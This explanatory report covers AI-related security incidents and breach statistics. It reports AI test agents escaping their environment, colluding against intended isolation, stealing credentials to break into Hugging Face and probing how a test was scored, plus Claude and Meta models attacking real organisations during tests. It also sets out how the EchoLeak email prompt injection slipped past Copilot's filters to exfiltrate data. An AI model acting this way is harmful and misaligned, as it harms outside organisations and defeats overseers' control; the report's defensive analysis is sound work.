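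### EchoLeak

Aim Labs, the research team of the security company Aim Security, found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that fits Willison's description closely. It named the flaw EchoLeak and published its analysis in June 2025. Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and workplace chats. The attack worked roughly like this:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
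2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and retrieved the attacker's email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions. It picked out sensitive information from the retrieved material and put it in the web address of an image in its answer.
4. The employee's browser tried to load the image, which sent the address, and the information in it, to the attacker.

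Security researchers call this a zero-click attack because the employee did not have to open the email or click on a link. However, the employee did have to ask Copilot something that made it retrieve the email. Aim Labs showed that an attacker could make this more likely by writing a long email that covered many subjects. The attack could reach only material the employee was allowed to see, which at many companies is a lot.

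Microsoft had safeguards against several of these steps, and the researchers got past each of them:

| Safeguard | How the attack avoided it |
|---|---|
| A filter that looked for instructions aimed at an AI | The email read as if it were addressed to its human recipient |
| A filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers | It missed a less common way of writing a link |
| A browser rule that allowed images only from approved sites | The approved sites included Microsoft services that would pass a request on to an outside address |

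The first of these safeguards was the most difficult to get right, because it had to classify ordinary English text by its purpose. The other two had gaps of a kind web developers have dealt with for decades. Microsoft could close those gaps without solving prompt injection, and doing so would block this route for extracting data.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs had reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft said the flaw had not affected any customers. A severity score measures what an attacker could do, so it can be high even when there are no known victims. EchoLeak was an exposure rather than a breach like the thefts through Drift and Fireworks.

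### How well the defences work

Developers have tried to stop prompt injection by training models to ignore it and by adding filters like Microsoft's. These defences often do better in their developers' tests than against a persistent attacker. *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested 12 defences against prompt injection and related attacks. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Most of the papers introducing those defences had reported attack success rates near zero, typically against a fixed list of known attacks.

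Anthropic published more informative figures in February 2026 with its model Claude Opus 4.6. It used an automated attacker that could try repeatedly, and tested the model in different settings. None of the attacks worked when the model was writing code. When it operated a computer through the screen, with extended reasoning turned on, the results were much worse:

| | Without extra safeguards | With extra safeguards |
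|---|---|---|
| Success within 200 attempts | 78.6% | 57.1% |

Without the safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would reach about 79% after eight attempts. The actual figure was no higher after 200, so attempts seem to have almost always failed on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others.

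Anthropic has released several stronger models since then, so these rates probably overstate the risk with its current ones. Repetition still matters, because an attacker can send a company 200 emails at almost no cost. At that volume, a 1% chance of success per email would be a serious problem unless someone noticed the failed attempts.

Another approach is to assume that the model will sometimes be fooled and to limit the consequences. Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich researchers built such a system, CaMeL, in 2025. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan. A second model reads the untrusted text but can't use any tools. Ordinary software then carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any step that would send it somewhere it shouldn't go.

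CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84% for the same kind of assistant without protection. Its guarantee is much stronger than a filter's because it does not depend on recognising an attack. But someone has to write the rules about where information may go, and the assistant becomes less useful for open-ended requests in which the next step should depend on what an email says. If a clinic writes "please send the attached form to our new accountant", the assistant has to act on an outsider's words to do its job.

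A company that buys its assistant usually cannot rebuild it this way, but it can often remove one of Willison's three abilities. Ostrand could let the meeting assistant draft messages and require the account manager to press "send". This would work only if she read the drafts and the assistant had no other way to send data out, such as the images EchoLeak used.

### The theft from Binance

The attack involved Binance's own AI tool, but no outsider is known to have tricked the tool with an email. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, Binance is the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and the 29 October theft may be the largest financial theft ever.

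The attackers stole funds. Binance's account of the attack does not describe any theft of customer data, and the company has promised to cover all losses. The attackers did steal credentials, which gave them the access they needed. The fullest description comes from Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, who summarises the report that Binance published on 3 November. It refers to three engineers as A, B and C:

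| Date in 2026 | What the attackers did | What they gained |
|---|---|---|
| June | Got Engineer A, who worked on Binance's wallets, to install a tampered copy of Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs | Knowledge of A's job and colleagues |
| September | Got Engineer B to run a fake employer's coding test on a work computer | Control of B's computer |
| 20 October | Used an internal AI tool from B's computer | Control of the computers of A and C, another wallet engineer |
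| 29 October, 17:15 to 19:56 | Logged on to C's computer and used A's credentials to start a program on Binance's servers | A way to submit transactions |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 UTC | Moved 233.46 million XRP, a cryptocurrency, out of five wallets | The first of the money |

In June, Engineer A had clicked on a search engine advertisement that led to the tampered software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the related credentials. This was the right response, but the attackers already knew whom to target. When they got into A's computer again in October, they found a token that let its holder deploy containers, which are software packages that run on a company's servers. The token was probably issued after June, since Binance had changed the earlier credentials.

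The sham interviews began when someone posing as a project director contacted Engineer B through a genuine recruitment site. A supposed HR representative then shared a social media account with personal photos and videos to build trust. B met the company's supposed chief executive by video. The coding test ran its malicious code during setup. According to Muncaster, the malware replaced part of a legitimate developer tool and avoided detection by the computer's security software.

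The attackers do not seem to have needed the private keys, the secret numbers that authorise payments from a wallet. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the day after the theft, said that the company had found no evidence of a leaked key and that the attackers had submitted withdrawals from a service container they had got into. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they ran their script against the service that signs transactions. If that service trusted requests from inside Binance's systems, it would have used the keys to sign the attackers' withdrawals. Protecting the keys is therefore not enough if an intruder can send commands to the software that uses them.

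This also helps explain why the theft was hard to stop. Binance received an internal alert about large transfers and moved to suspend withdrawals, but some unauthorised transfers still went through. AsiaOne reports that Binance had to create new procedures for removing the attackers' authorisations, and that the last unauthorised transfer was at 23:56, nearly four hours after the first.

In Binance's later account of the theft, the wallets belonged to the exchange and the computers belonged to its staff. This does not support an earlier comment by Kathryn Westmore, a financial crime specialist, which Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. She said that security on users' own devices would have played a part in whether the attackers targeted their wallets.

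### Who took the money, and how much is frozen

The FBI and the US Secret Service blamed the theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). North Korea denies the accusation. The thieves spent days exchanging the money for other cryptocurrencies, mostly Ethereum, in thousands of seemingly automated transactions.

Cryptocurrency companies froze much of the money before the thieves could cash it in. Binance put the frozen amount at about $3 billion on 30 October and $2.85 billion on 3 November. *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) gives $2.7 billion and reports that a court has authorised the US Justice Department to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of it. Changes in cryptocurrency prices might explain why the total kept falling. By any of these figures, more than half of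 the $6.3 billion was still missing.

Victims of data theft have no remedy comparable to freezing an account. Neither Notion nor Uber could take back the stolen data, which was transcripts in Notion's case and images of driver's licences in Uber's.

### Was the victim's AI the new part?

Ori Segal, chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues that the novelty was that the victim had AI, not that the attacker did. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal says none of the other steps required an AI model. Those steps were a poisoned package manager, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad.

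The known sequence supports the claim that the other steps were old. US authorities blamed the same North Korean group for a $308 million theft in 2024 that began with a malicious script presented as a pre-employment test, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Blames North Korea for $308M Cryptocurrency Hack*. The tampered copy of Homebrew is the same kind of trick as the Roblox cheats that Hudson Rock linked to the Vercel breach.

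The attackers may still have used AI for a step that did not require it. Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research targets and deceive people. AI makes a fictitious company with several convincing employees easier to produce. But this belief is about these hackers in general, and Binance has not published evidence that they used AI in its case. Segal's claim about what the attack required is therefore better supported than any claim about what the attackers used.

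It is harder to judge how much Binance's own AI tool mattered. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the published accounts do not explain what the tool did or how it gave them control of two more computers. At least three explanations are possible:

- The tool could run commands on colleagues' computers, and the attackers simply asked it to, using B's login.
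- They planted instructions in something that the tool read while it was working for A and C, which would be prompt injection.
- They altered the tool itself, so that it delivered malware to the people who used it.

Only the second would depend on a weakness specific to language models. In the other two cases, a conventional tool for managing computers or distributing software would have worked just as well, and intruders have long used such tools to move around a company's systems. Binance says it rebuilt the AI tool and its access controls. This suggests the tool had too much access, or that too many people could use it, but a company would probably rebuild both after any serious intrusion.

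Some coverage overstates the tool's role. The Jerusalem Post says the novelty was using Binance's AI models "to carry out the attack", and Constantin writes that the attackers used the tool to take control of the exchange's wallets. In the published sequence, the attackers used it to reach two engineers' computers, nine days before they took any money. They then needed A's token, C's computer and a signing service that accepted their requests.

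The tool may still have been important. The attackers had controlled B's computer since September, but the published accounts don't indicate that they used it to reach the wallet team's computers before they used the tool on 20 October. They might have found another route eventually. On present evidence, AI contributed to the attack's success, and the broad deployment permission contributed at least as much.

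Segal also says that this is the first large incident to publicly raise the question of what hackers can do with a victim's AI tools. That is roughly right if Segal means tools a company runs for its own staff. Attackers had already exploited AI products at Drift and Context.ai, but those belonged to suppliers. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face also differed, because AI agents carried it out.

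Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so it could benefit from alarm about fake interviews. But Segal mainly advises running an unknown employer's code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards, which does not require the company's product. Segal doubts that employees can learn to spot a fake interview, because real interviews also normally involve downloading and running code.

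Segal also points out that an employee who becomes suspicious after such an interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job on a company laptop. There is no evidence that this happened at Binance. But more than a month may have passed between the coding test and the attackers' use of the AI tool, and an early report from Engineer B could have given Binance time to remove the attackers. Segal suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish anyone who reports such an interview.

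## The Hugging Face intrusion by AI agents under test

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems and did not know that the agents had got out of the test. Nobody directed the individual steps of the intrusion, unlike the attack on Binance, which people carried out with the help of an AI tool.

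When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents had carried it out. Five days later, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible.

### What the agents reached

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and to several credentials that its services used. The company found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or Spaces (small web apps that users publish on the site). It also checked its own published software and found it clean. These findings were the important part for most users, because an altered model could have harmed anyone who downloaded it, much as the malicious versions of LiteLLM did.

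As at Fireworks, the list of losses grew:

| | Hugging Face's notice of 16 July | Later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' data | Still checking | Five datasets, and some records of searches |
| Credentials | Several, used by its services | Included access to its private network, cloud accounts, code and workplace chat |
| Source code | Not mentioned | Four private repositories downloaded |
| Public models and apps | No evidence of tampering | Unaffected |

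Hugging Face published the details about customers' data in a timeline in late July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a passage saying that the names and files of the five datasets suggest a connection with the test the agents were taking. OpenAI described the longer list of credentials and the four code repositories in a technical report in August.

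The agents could also change some of Hugging Face's code. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports that the company's review found no unauthorised changes. OpenAI says an agent modified one private repository and proposed the change, but that it was never released. The two accounts probably differ only in whether they count an unreleased change.

### Detection and response

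Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security alerts, and says it discovered the intrusion by connecting several of them. According to noze, several monitoring systems detected signs of the attack while it was under way, but the company's systems rated them too low. The agents were inside for about two and a half days, mostly over a weekend, before the security team cut their network access on Monday 13 July. The language model may well have found the intrusion sooner than people would have, but not soon enough to prevent the thefts.

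The company then had to work out what more than 17,000 recorded actions had done. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It gave the logs to its own AI agents instead, which reconstructed the sequence and listed the credentials involved. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days.

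Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from going to another AI vendor. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that later decoding revealed. A company that stopped at the simple search could have left many stolen credentials working, as Aqua Security did on a smaller scale after the first Trivy attack.

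Hugging Face advises other companies to have such a model ready before an attack. That is much easier for a company that hosts AI models than for Ostrand, which probably has no suitable hardware.

The company also closed the weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected machines, and replaced the stolen credentials and, as a precaution, others. It tightened the rules on what can run on its servers and changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens.

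### How the two companies connected their cases

On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its own research systems. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI had gone about a week without knowing of the breach.

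The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Most ran on an internal research model, and others ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with some of its usual safeguards turned off so that OpenAI could measure its full ability. They escaped the test environment through a flaw in a software service inside it, then got into Hugging Face's systems using credentials they found online and weaknesses in the company's dataset processing.

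OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report for the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack.

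Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal the test's answers, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents had already found a way to produce correct answers, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. As far as the researchers know, OpenAI had not built the check that the agents broke into Hugging Face to get around.

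Many of these agents were given tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI says that no model has solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The researchers' account of the motive is probably the better one because, unlike Hugging Face, they could read the agents' reasoning. But they had only six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from their report, though they say they disclose any redaction important to their conclusions.

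### What is new for a company's exposure

The companies that lost data through Drift or Fireworks had connected those suppliers to their systems or sent them data. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, but the agents did not use that relationship. They inferred that Hugging Face might host material related to their test. A company that reviews all its suppliers can still be exposed to this kind of intrusion, because the intruder can come from a test the company has never heard of.

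The intruder also had no criminal buyer for what it stole. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the timeline, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Hugging Face therefore avoided the threats and ransom demands that followed the Klue breach. But the security company HiddenLayer found Hugging Face configuration files and credential material that the agents had left where anyone could reach them. Criminals could have used any credential they found there before Hugging Face replaced it.

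Speed was the third difference. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. An ordinary script can work faster, as in the Drift thefts, but only after someone has decided where to look. The agents also made those decisions themselves, and when one route failed they tried another.

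Most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions achieved nothing. This made the agents harder to catch, because the few successful steps were hidden among thousands of failures. In *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders".

### Familiar faults with credentials

The weaknesses were ordinary. According to the extracts in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face wrote that a capable human attacker could have used the same ones, and that they included "overly broad access, and long-lived credentials".

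OpenAI's report supports this. Around midnight on 11 July, an agent used a single credential, taken from a tool that manages access to Hugging Face's servers, to list about 54 groups of servers and get administrator-equivalent access to at least one. noze, summarising Hugging Face's timeline, says the credential gave access to several groups because someone had mistakenly given a shared account full administrator rights. OpenAI does not say whether the rights were a mistake, but in both accounts one credential gave access to far more than the machine the agents had started from.

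The agents also used stolen credentials for Hugging Face's private network to get around protections on its source code. They obtained dozens of keys for other companies' services as well.

The attack relied on leaked credentials from the start. On 10 July an agent found 14 working tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed in a public dataset. Those users' mistakes helped the agents attack Hugging Face, whereas in most of the earlier breaches a supplier's mistake exposed its customers.

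OpenAI had similar problems. Many of its test agents shared one credential for the internal software service, and in June they used it and a flaw to become administrators. OpenAI withdrew that credential in early July, so it does not explain the later escape to Hugging Face. On 19 July, in a separate intrusion into OpenAI's systems, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from the service where the company stores them.

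### The testing supplier that three developers shared

OpenAI ran the Hugging Face test on its own machines. A separate group of incidents involved Irregular, a company that builds and runs security tests for AI developers.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its test runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but the machines in Irregular's test environment did have it, and neither company had noticed.

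In the most serious incident, Claude was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. Claude took credentials from the real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of its data. In another incident, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used that company's credentials to get further into its systems.

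OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website during an Irregular test, again because a fictional target shared the site's name. This could be the same website that Claude attacked, but neither developer has said so.

Meta confirmed that one of its models had also exploited a weakness in an outside service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, quotes Irregular's spokesperson as saying that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. It is therefore well established that Meta and Anthropic shared a supplier. The claims that Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the victim's systems are less certain, because they come from unnamed sources cited by The Information.

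Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had breached other organisations, though the headline *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) could be read to mean that outsiders had breached the three developers.

The number of victims is also unknown. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* reports that Irregular would not give a total and argued that the cases were "not materially separate incidents" because they came from one test scenario. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that a shared cause does not make several incidents one. He seems right, at least from the victims' side, because each organisation has its own credentials to replace and customers to inform.

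Suppose a tester invents a dental software company for an exercise and calls it Ostrand, unaware that a real company has that name. If the test machines can reach the internet, a model could mistake the real Ostrand's booking site for its assigned target and attack it. Ostrand would have no contract with the tester or the model's developer, and might never find out about the attack. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

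### California's suit and the question of who pays

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit accuses the company of unfair business practices and creating a public nuisance. The suit also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

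Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI's own chronology partly supports this. On 27 June a security tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and decided that the test did not have to stop. On 5 July they found that agents had taken control of the internal software service. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders had not understood the significance of the agents' message board. It also accepts that, in hindsight, some early signs could have led it to act sooner.

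OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that the suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Pusateri also pointed to the company's technical reports and stronger safeguards. The Irregular incidents show that OpenAI is not alone, though Anthropic stresses that its own models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake, while OpenAI's broke through a barrier.

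The suit may not settle it either, because California brought the case, not Hugging Face. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation it proves. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. They could be far larger if the court counted every misled user separately. The state also seeks restitution of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained, but Hugging Face's costs for investigators and rebuilt servers brought OpenAI no money. Hugging Face would probably need its own claim to recover those costs.

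The Alabama Attorney General also announced a subpoena in August (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). Schneier asks why the US has not charged OpenAI under its main computer crime law, and compares the attack to the Morris worm, an experiment that escaped onto the early internet. Proving intent would be a major obstacle, since nobody at OpenAI is known to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

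## What breach statistics show about AI adoption

Every breach described so far involved an AI company, an AI tool or AI-written code, so these cases cannot show whether companies that adopt AI suffer more breaches than companies that don't. The statistics people usually cite on this question come from annual studies by Verizon and IBM (2026). These studies cover far more cases, but they also include only organisations where something had already gone wrong.

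Most of the breaches described here are also too recent to appear in either study. Verizon's latest covers 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025, and IBM's covers March 2025 to February 2026. Both periods include the Drift thefts, but neither includes the breaches at Vercel, Klue, Fireworks and Binance or the attacks on LiteLLM and Hugging Face.

### What Verizon's figures count

According to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), almost a hundred contributors supply its cases, including police forces, insurers and firms that investigate attacks. In Verizon's *2026 Breach Impact Study* (2026), a companion study of insurance claims, the same research team calls this "a sample of convenience". The cases come from whoever can and will share them. Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025) gives 12,195 breaches for the previous edition, so the total almost doubled in a year, but that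 could reflect better reporting as well as more crime. Percentages are a safer guide, although they do not all have the same denominator:

| | Year before | Latest | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party was involved | 30% | 48% | All breaches |
| Attackers got in through a software flaw | 20% | 31% | Breaches not due to error or misuse |
| Attackers got in by abusing credentials | 22% | 13% | The same, but with a narrower definition than before |
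| Employees regularly use AI on company devices | 15% | 45% | Employees, whether or not the company approved the tool |

The third-party figure covers more than breaches at suppliers. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* lists three kinds of case that count towards it: the supplier stored the company's data, as Fireworks stored Notion's transcripts; it had a connection into the company's systems, as Drift did; or it only made flawed software that the company ran on its own machines. Alex Pinto, who leads the research, defended including such flaws in the previous edition because "your choice of vendor influences if you are vulnerable or not", Security Management reports.

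The 48% of breaches that involved third parties therefore includes some that did not begin at a supplier, and it overlaps with the 31% in which attackers exploited software flaws. The third-party figure is about 10,600 of 22,000 breaches, and the software-flaw figure is about 6,200 of 19,905. If every breach involving an exploited flaw also counted as a third-party breach, such breaches would make up more than half of the third-party total. The real proportion is presumably lower, but part of the rise in the third-party share from 30% to 48% probably reflects more attacks on flawed software. Those attacks could increase even if suppliers held no more of their customers' data.

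The 48% includes payroll companies as well as chatbot vendors, so the rise could have nothing to do with AI, though it is also consistent with the worry that AI tools add risky suppliers.

The definition of credential abuse changed this year. Orlando (2026), in *What the Verizon DBIR tells us about how breaches happen in 2026*, explains that pretexting is now counted as a separate entry point. In pretexting, an attacker invents a situation and deals with the victim directly, like the callers who posed as IT support to get into Salesforce accounts. Under the old definition, credential abuse would have been 16%, so the new definition accounts for three points of the nine-point fall.

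An entry point is also only the first step of an attack. Orlando notes that attackers abused credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, and that it is unclear where large thefts of OAuth tokens fit among the entry points. Orlando works for Push Security, which sells protection against stolen logins and so benefits when companies worry about them, but the breaches described earlier support the point. In the Salesloft breach, the attacker did most of the damage with stolen tokens, though nobody has explained how they first got into the company's GitHub account.

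Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) links the rise in exploited flaws to attackers' use of AI. AI may have helped attackers, but the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw had already risen from 15% to 20% the year before. Companies had also become slower to fix flaws, fully fixing 26% of those on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack, down from 38%. An unpatched flaw also doesn't show that the victim had adopted AI.

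### How much employee AI use is unapproved

The same press release says employee use of unapproved "shadow AI" tripled to 45%. This contradicts Verizon's summary, in which the 45% covers regular AI users on company devices, "authorized or not". The summary is the better source because it gives the definition. At a company that bought ChatGPT for everyone, as Samsung now has, every regular user would count towards the 45%.

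The summary's figures give a rough estimate of unapproved use. If the earlier two-thirds figure for personal accounts holds for regular users, about 30% of all employees regularly use AI at work through a personal account. The same calculation for the previous year gives a little over 10%, so this use also seems to have tripled.

However, personal accounts are an imperfect measure of shadow AI. The Vercel employee signed up for AI Office Suite with a work account, so a count of personal accounts would have missed the connection involved in the breach.

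Verizon also has data from software that detects employees sending restricted information out of the company. In that data, shadow AI became the third most common violation without malicious intent, and its share quadrupled from the year before. Employees most often submitted source code, as Samsung's engineers had, and 3.2% of the violations involved research or technical documents. These violations broke company rules but may have led to few breaches. The count also depends on what companies set the software to look for, so shadow AI's share may have grown partly because more companies started watching for AI sites.

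Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that IBM's study found shadow AI was involved in 43% of security incidents, more than double the share a year earlier. This doesn't show that shadow AI caused those incidents. If employees used unapproved AI at 20% of companies one year and 43% the next, investigators who looked for it after each incident would find it in 20% and then 43% of cases, even if it had never caused one. AI use at work tripled over roughly the same period, so some of the increase would have come from wider use alone.

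### IBM's average cost of a breach

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, carried out the study of 602 breached organisations, and IBM paid for it and analysed the results. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Ponemon interviewed more than 3,550 security and executive leaders, about six per organisation.

The average breach cost $4.99 million. The $6 million average in ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* is IBM's figure for breaches in which the attackers used AI. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* also gives $6 million for model inversion, an attack that reconstructs a model's training data from its answers.

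The $4.99 million average is a record and 12% more than the year before, but that year was unusually low. *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (Kessem, 2025) gives averages of $4.44 million for 2025 and $4.88 million for 2024, so the increase over two years is only about 2%. Kessem, who works for IBM, credited the fall in 2025 to faster containment by AI-powered defences. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) links this year's rise to AI-powered attacks. Both explanations could be right, but IBM sells AI security products, and both help to sell them. With about 600 organisations in the sample, a few very expensive breaches can also change the yearly average.

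Part of each cost is an estimate, because a company can't tell from its accounts how many customers would have stayed without the breach. Lost business, together with detection and escalation, made up 63% of the total.

AI appears in the study in four different ways, which are easy to confuse:

- Attackers used AI in one in four malicious breaches, 56% more than a year earlier.
- Attackers targeted AI models or applications at more than 20% of the organisations, compared with 13% a year earlier.
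- Employees used AI without approval, which is the 43% figure.
- Defenders used AI and automation, which went with lower costs.

Only the targeting of AI systems and the use of unapproved tools concern a victim's own adoption of AI. When AI systems were targeted, the most common causes IBM found were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and badly configured cloud systems (27%). Attackers therefore mostly went through the ordinary software around the model, as in the incidents described earlier.

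Victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI, and a survey might well count a suspicion like that of Vercel's chief executive as a confirmed case. Verizon had firmer evidence because it worked with Anthropic on the cases of 793 attackers whom Anthropic had penalised for misusing its models. Orlando reports that the median attacker sought help with about 15 known techniques, and that less than 2.5% of these were rare. But the records leave out attackers Anthropic didn't catch.

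The extra $1 million for AI-enabled breaches may not be due to AI either. IBM found that these attacks were concentrated in financial services and energy, where breaches cost $6.3 million and $5.2 million on average. A bank's breach would probably have been expensive even if the attackers had not used AI.

### What the missing access controls can prove

IBM reports that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls, meaning limits on who and what could use their AI systems. The figure covers only the organisations where attackers targeted AI models or applications, which were roughly a fifth of the 602 studied, or about 120. Some accounts of the study apply it more loosely.

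The figure a year earlier was 97% and, judging by Kessem's numbers, covered about 78 organisations. The number of organisations breached despite having proper controls therefore rose from about two to about ten, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

The 92% sounds like proof that missing controls cause breaches. To know whether they even go together, one would also need to know how many companies without a breach lack the same controls. Suppose that 1,000 companies use AI and 50 of them have an AI-related breach in a year. At IBM's rate, 46 of the 50 lacked controls and 4 had them. The shares of all companies in the first column below are hypothetical:

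| Companies lacking controls, out of 1,000 | Breach rate without controls | Breach rate with controls | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 46 of 500, or 9.2% | 4 of 500, or 0.8% | 11.5 |
| 750 | 46 of 750, or 6.1% | 4 of 250, or 1.6% | 3.8 |
| 900 | 46 of 900, or 5.1% | 4 of 100, or 4.0% | 1.3 |
| 950 | 46 of 950, or 4.8% | 4 of 50, or 8.0% | 0.6 |

The relative risk is the breach rate without controls divided by the breach rate with them. Even when 92% of breached companies lacked controls, this ratio depends on how many companies lack them overall. If half of all companies do, the breach rate is 11.5 times as high without controls. If 90% do, it is only about 1.3 times as high, and if 95% do, companies without controls have a lower breach rate than the others.

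In general, if b is the share of breached companies that lack the control and q is the share of all companies that lack it, then:

relative risk = [b ÷ (1 − b)] ÷ [q ÷ (1 − q)]

With b at 0.92, the first bracket is 11.5. The total number of breaches cancels out, so the choice of 50 makes no difference.

IBM reports that 40% of organisations in its study used access controls on AI models and data, so the actual value of q, the share without controls, was 0.6 in this sample. The formula then gives 11.5 ÷ 1.5, or about 7.7. Among these breached organisations, those without controls were therefore about 7.7 times as likely to report an attack on their AI as those with them.

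This ratio is suggestive but probably too high. A company may have had some controls without having "proper" ones, in which case the real q is above 0.6 and the ratio is lower. A company that has just lost data through an AI system is also likely to decide that its controls weren't proper. Everyone in the sample had suffered a breach, so the ratio can't be generalized to all companies.

Even a reliable ratio would not show that the missing controls caused the breaches. Suppose 500 companies adopt AI heavily and 500 lightly, and that controls have no effect. Each year 10% of the heavy adopters and 1% of the light adopters have an AI-related breach, because the heavy adopters have more systems to attack. Suppose also that the heavy adopters were in a hurry, so 450 of them lack controls, compared with 200 of the light adopters. Then 47 of the 650 companies without controls have a breach (7.2%),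 compared with 8 of the 350 with controls (2.3%), a threefold difference that comes entirely from how heavily the companies use AI.

Access controls may still be well worth having, but the evidence for them has to come from how particular attacks worked. At Uber, for example, a separate storage environment kept the intruder away from other data.

### Savings from AI used in defence

IBM found that breaches cost $1.93 million less at organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security than at organisations that used none. The press release refers only to companies that "reported using" such tools, omitting that the comparison is between extensive use and none.

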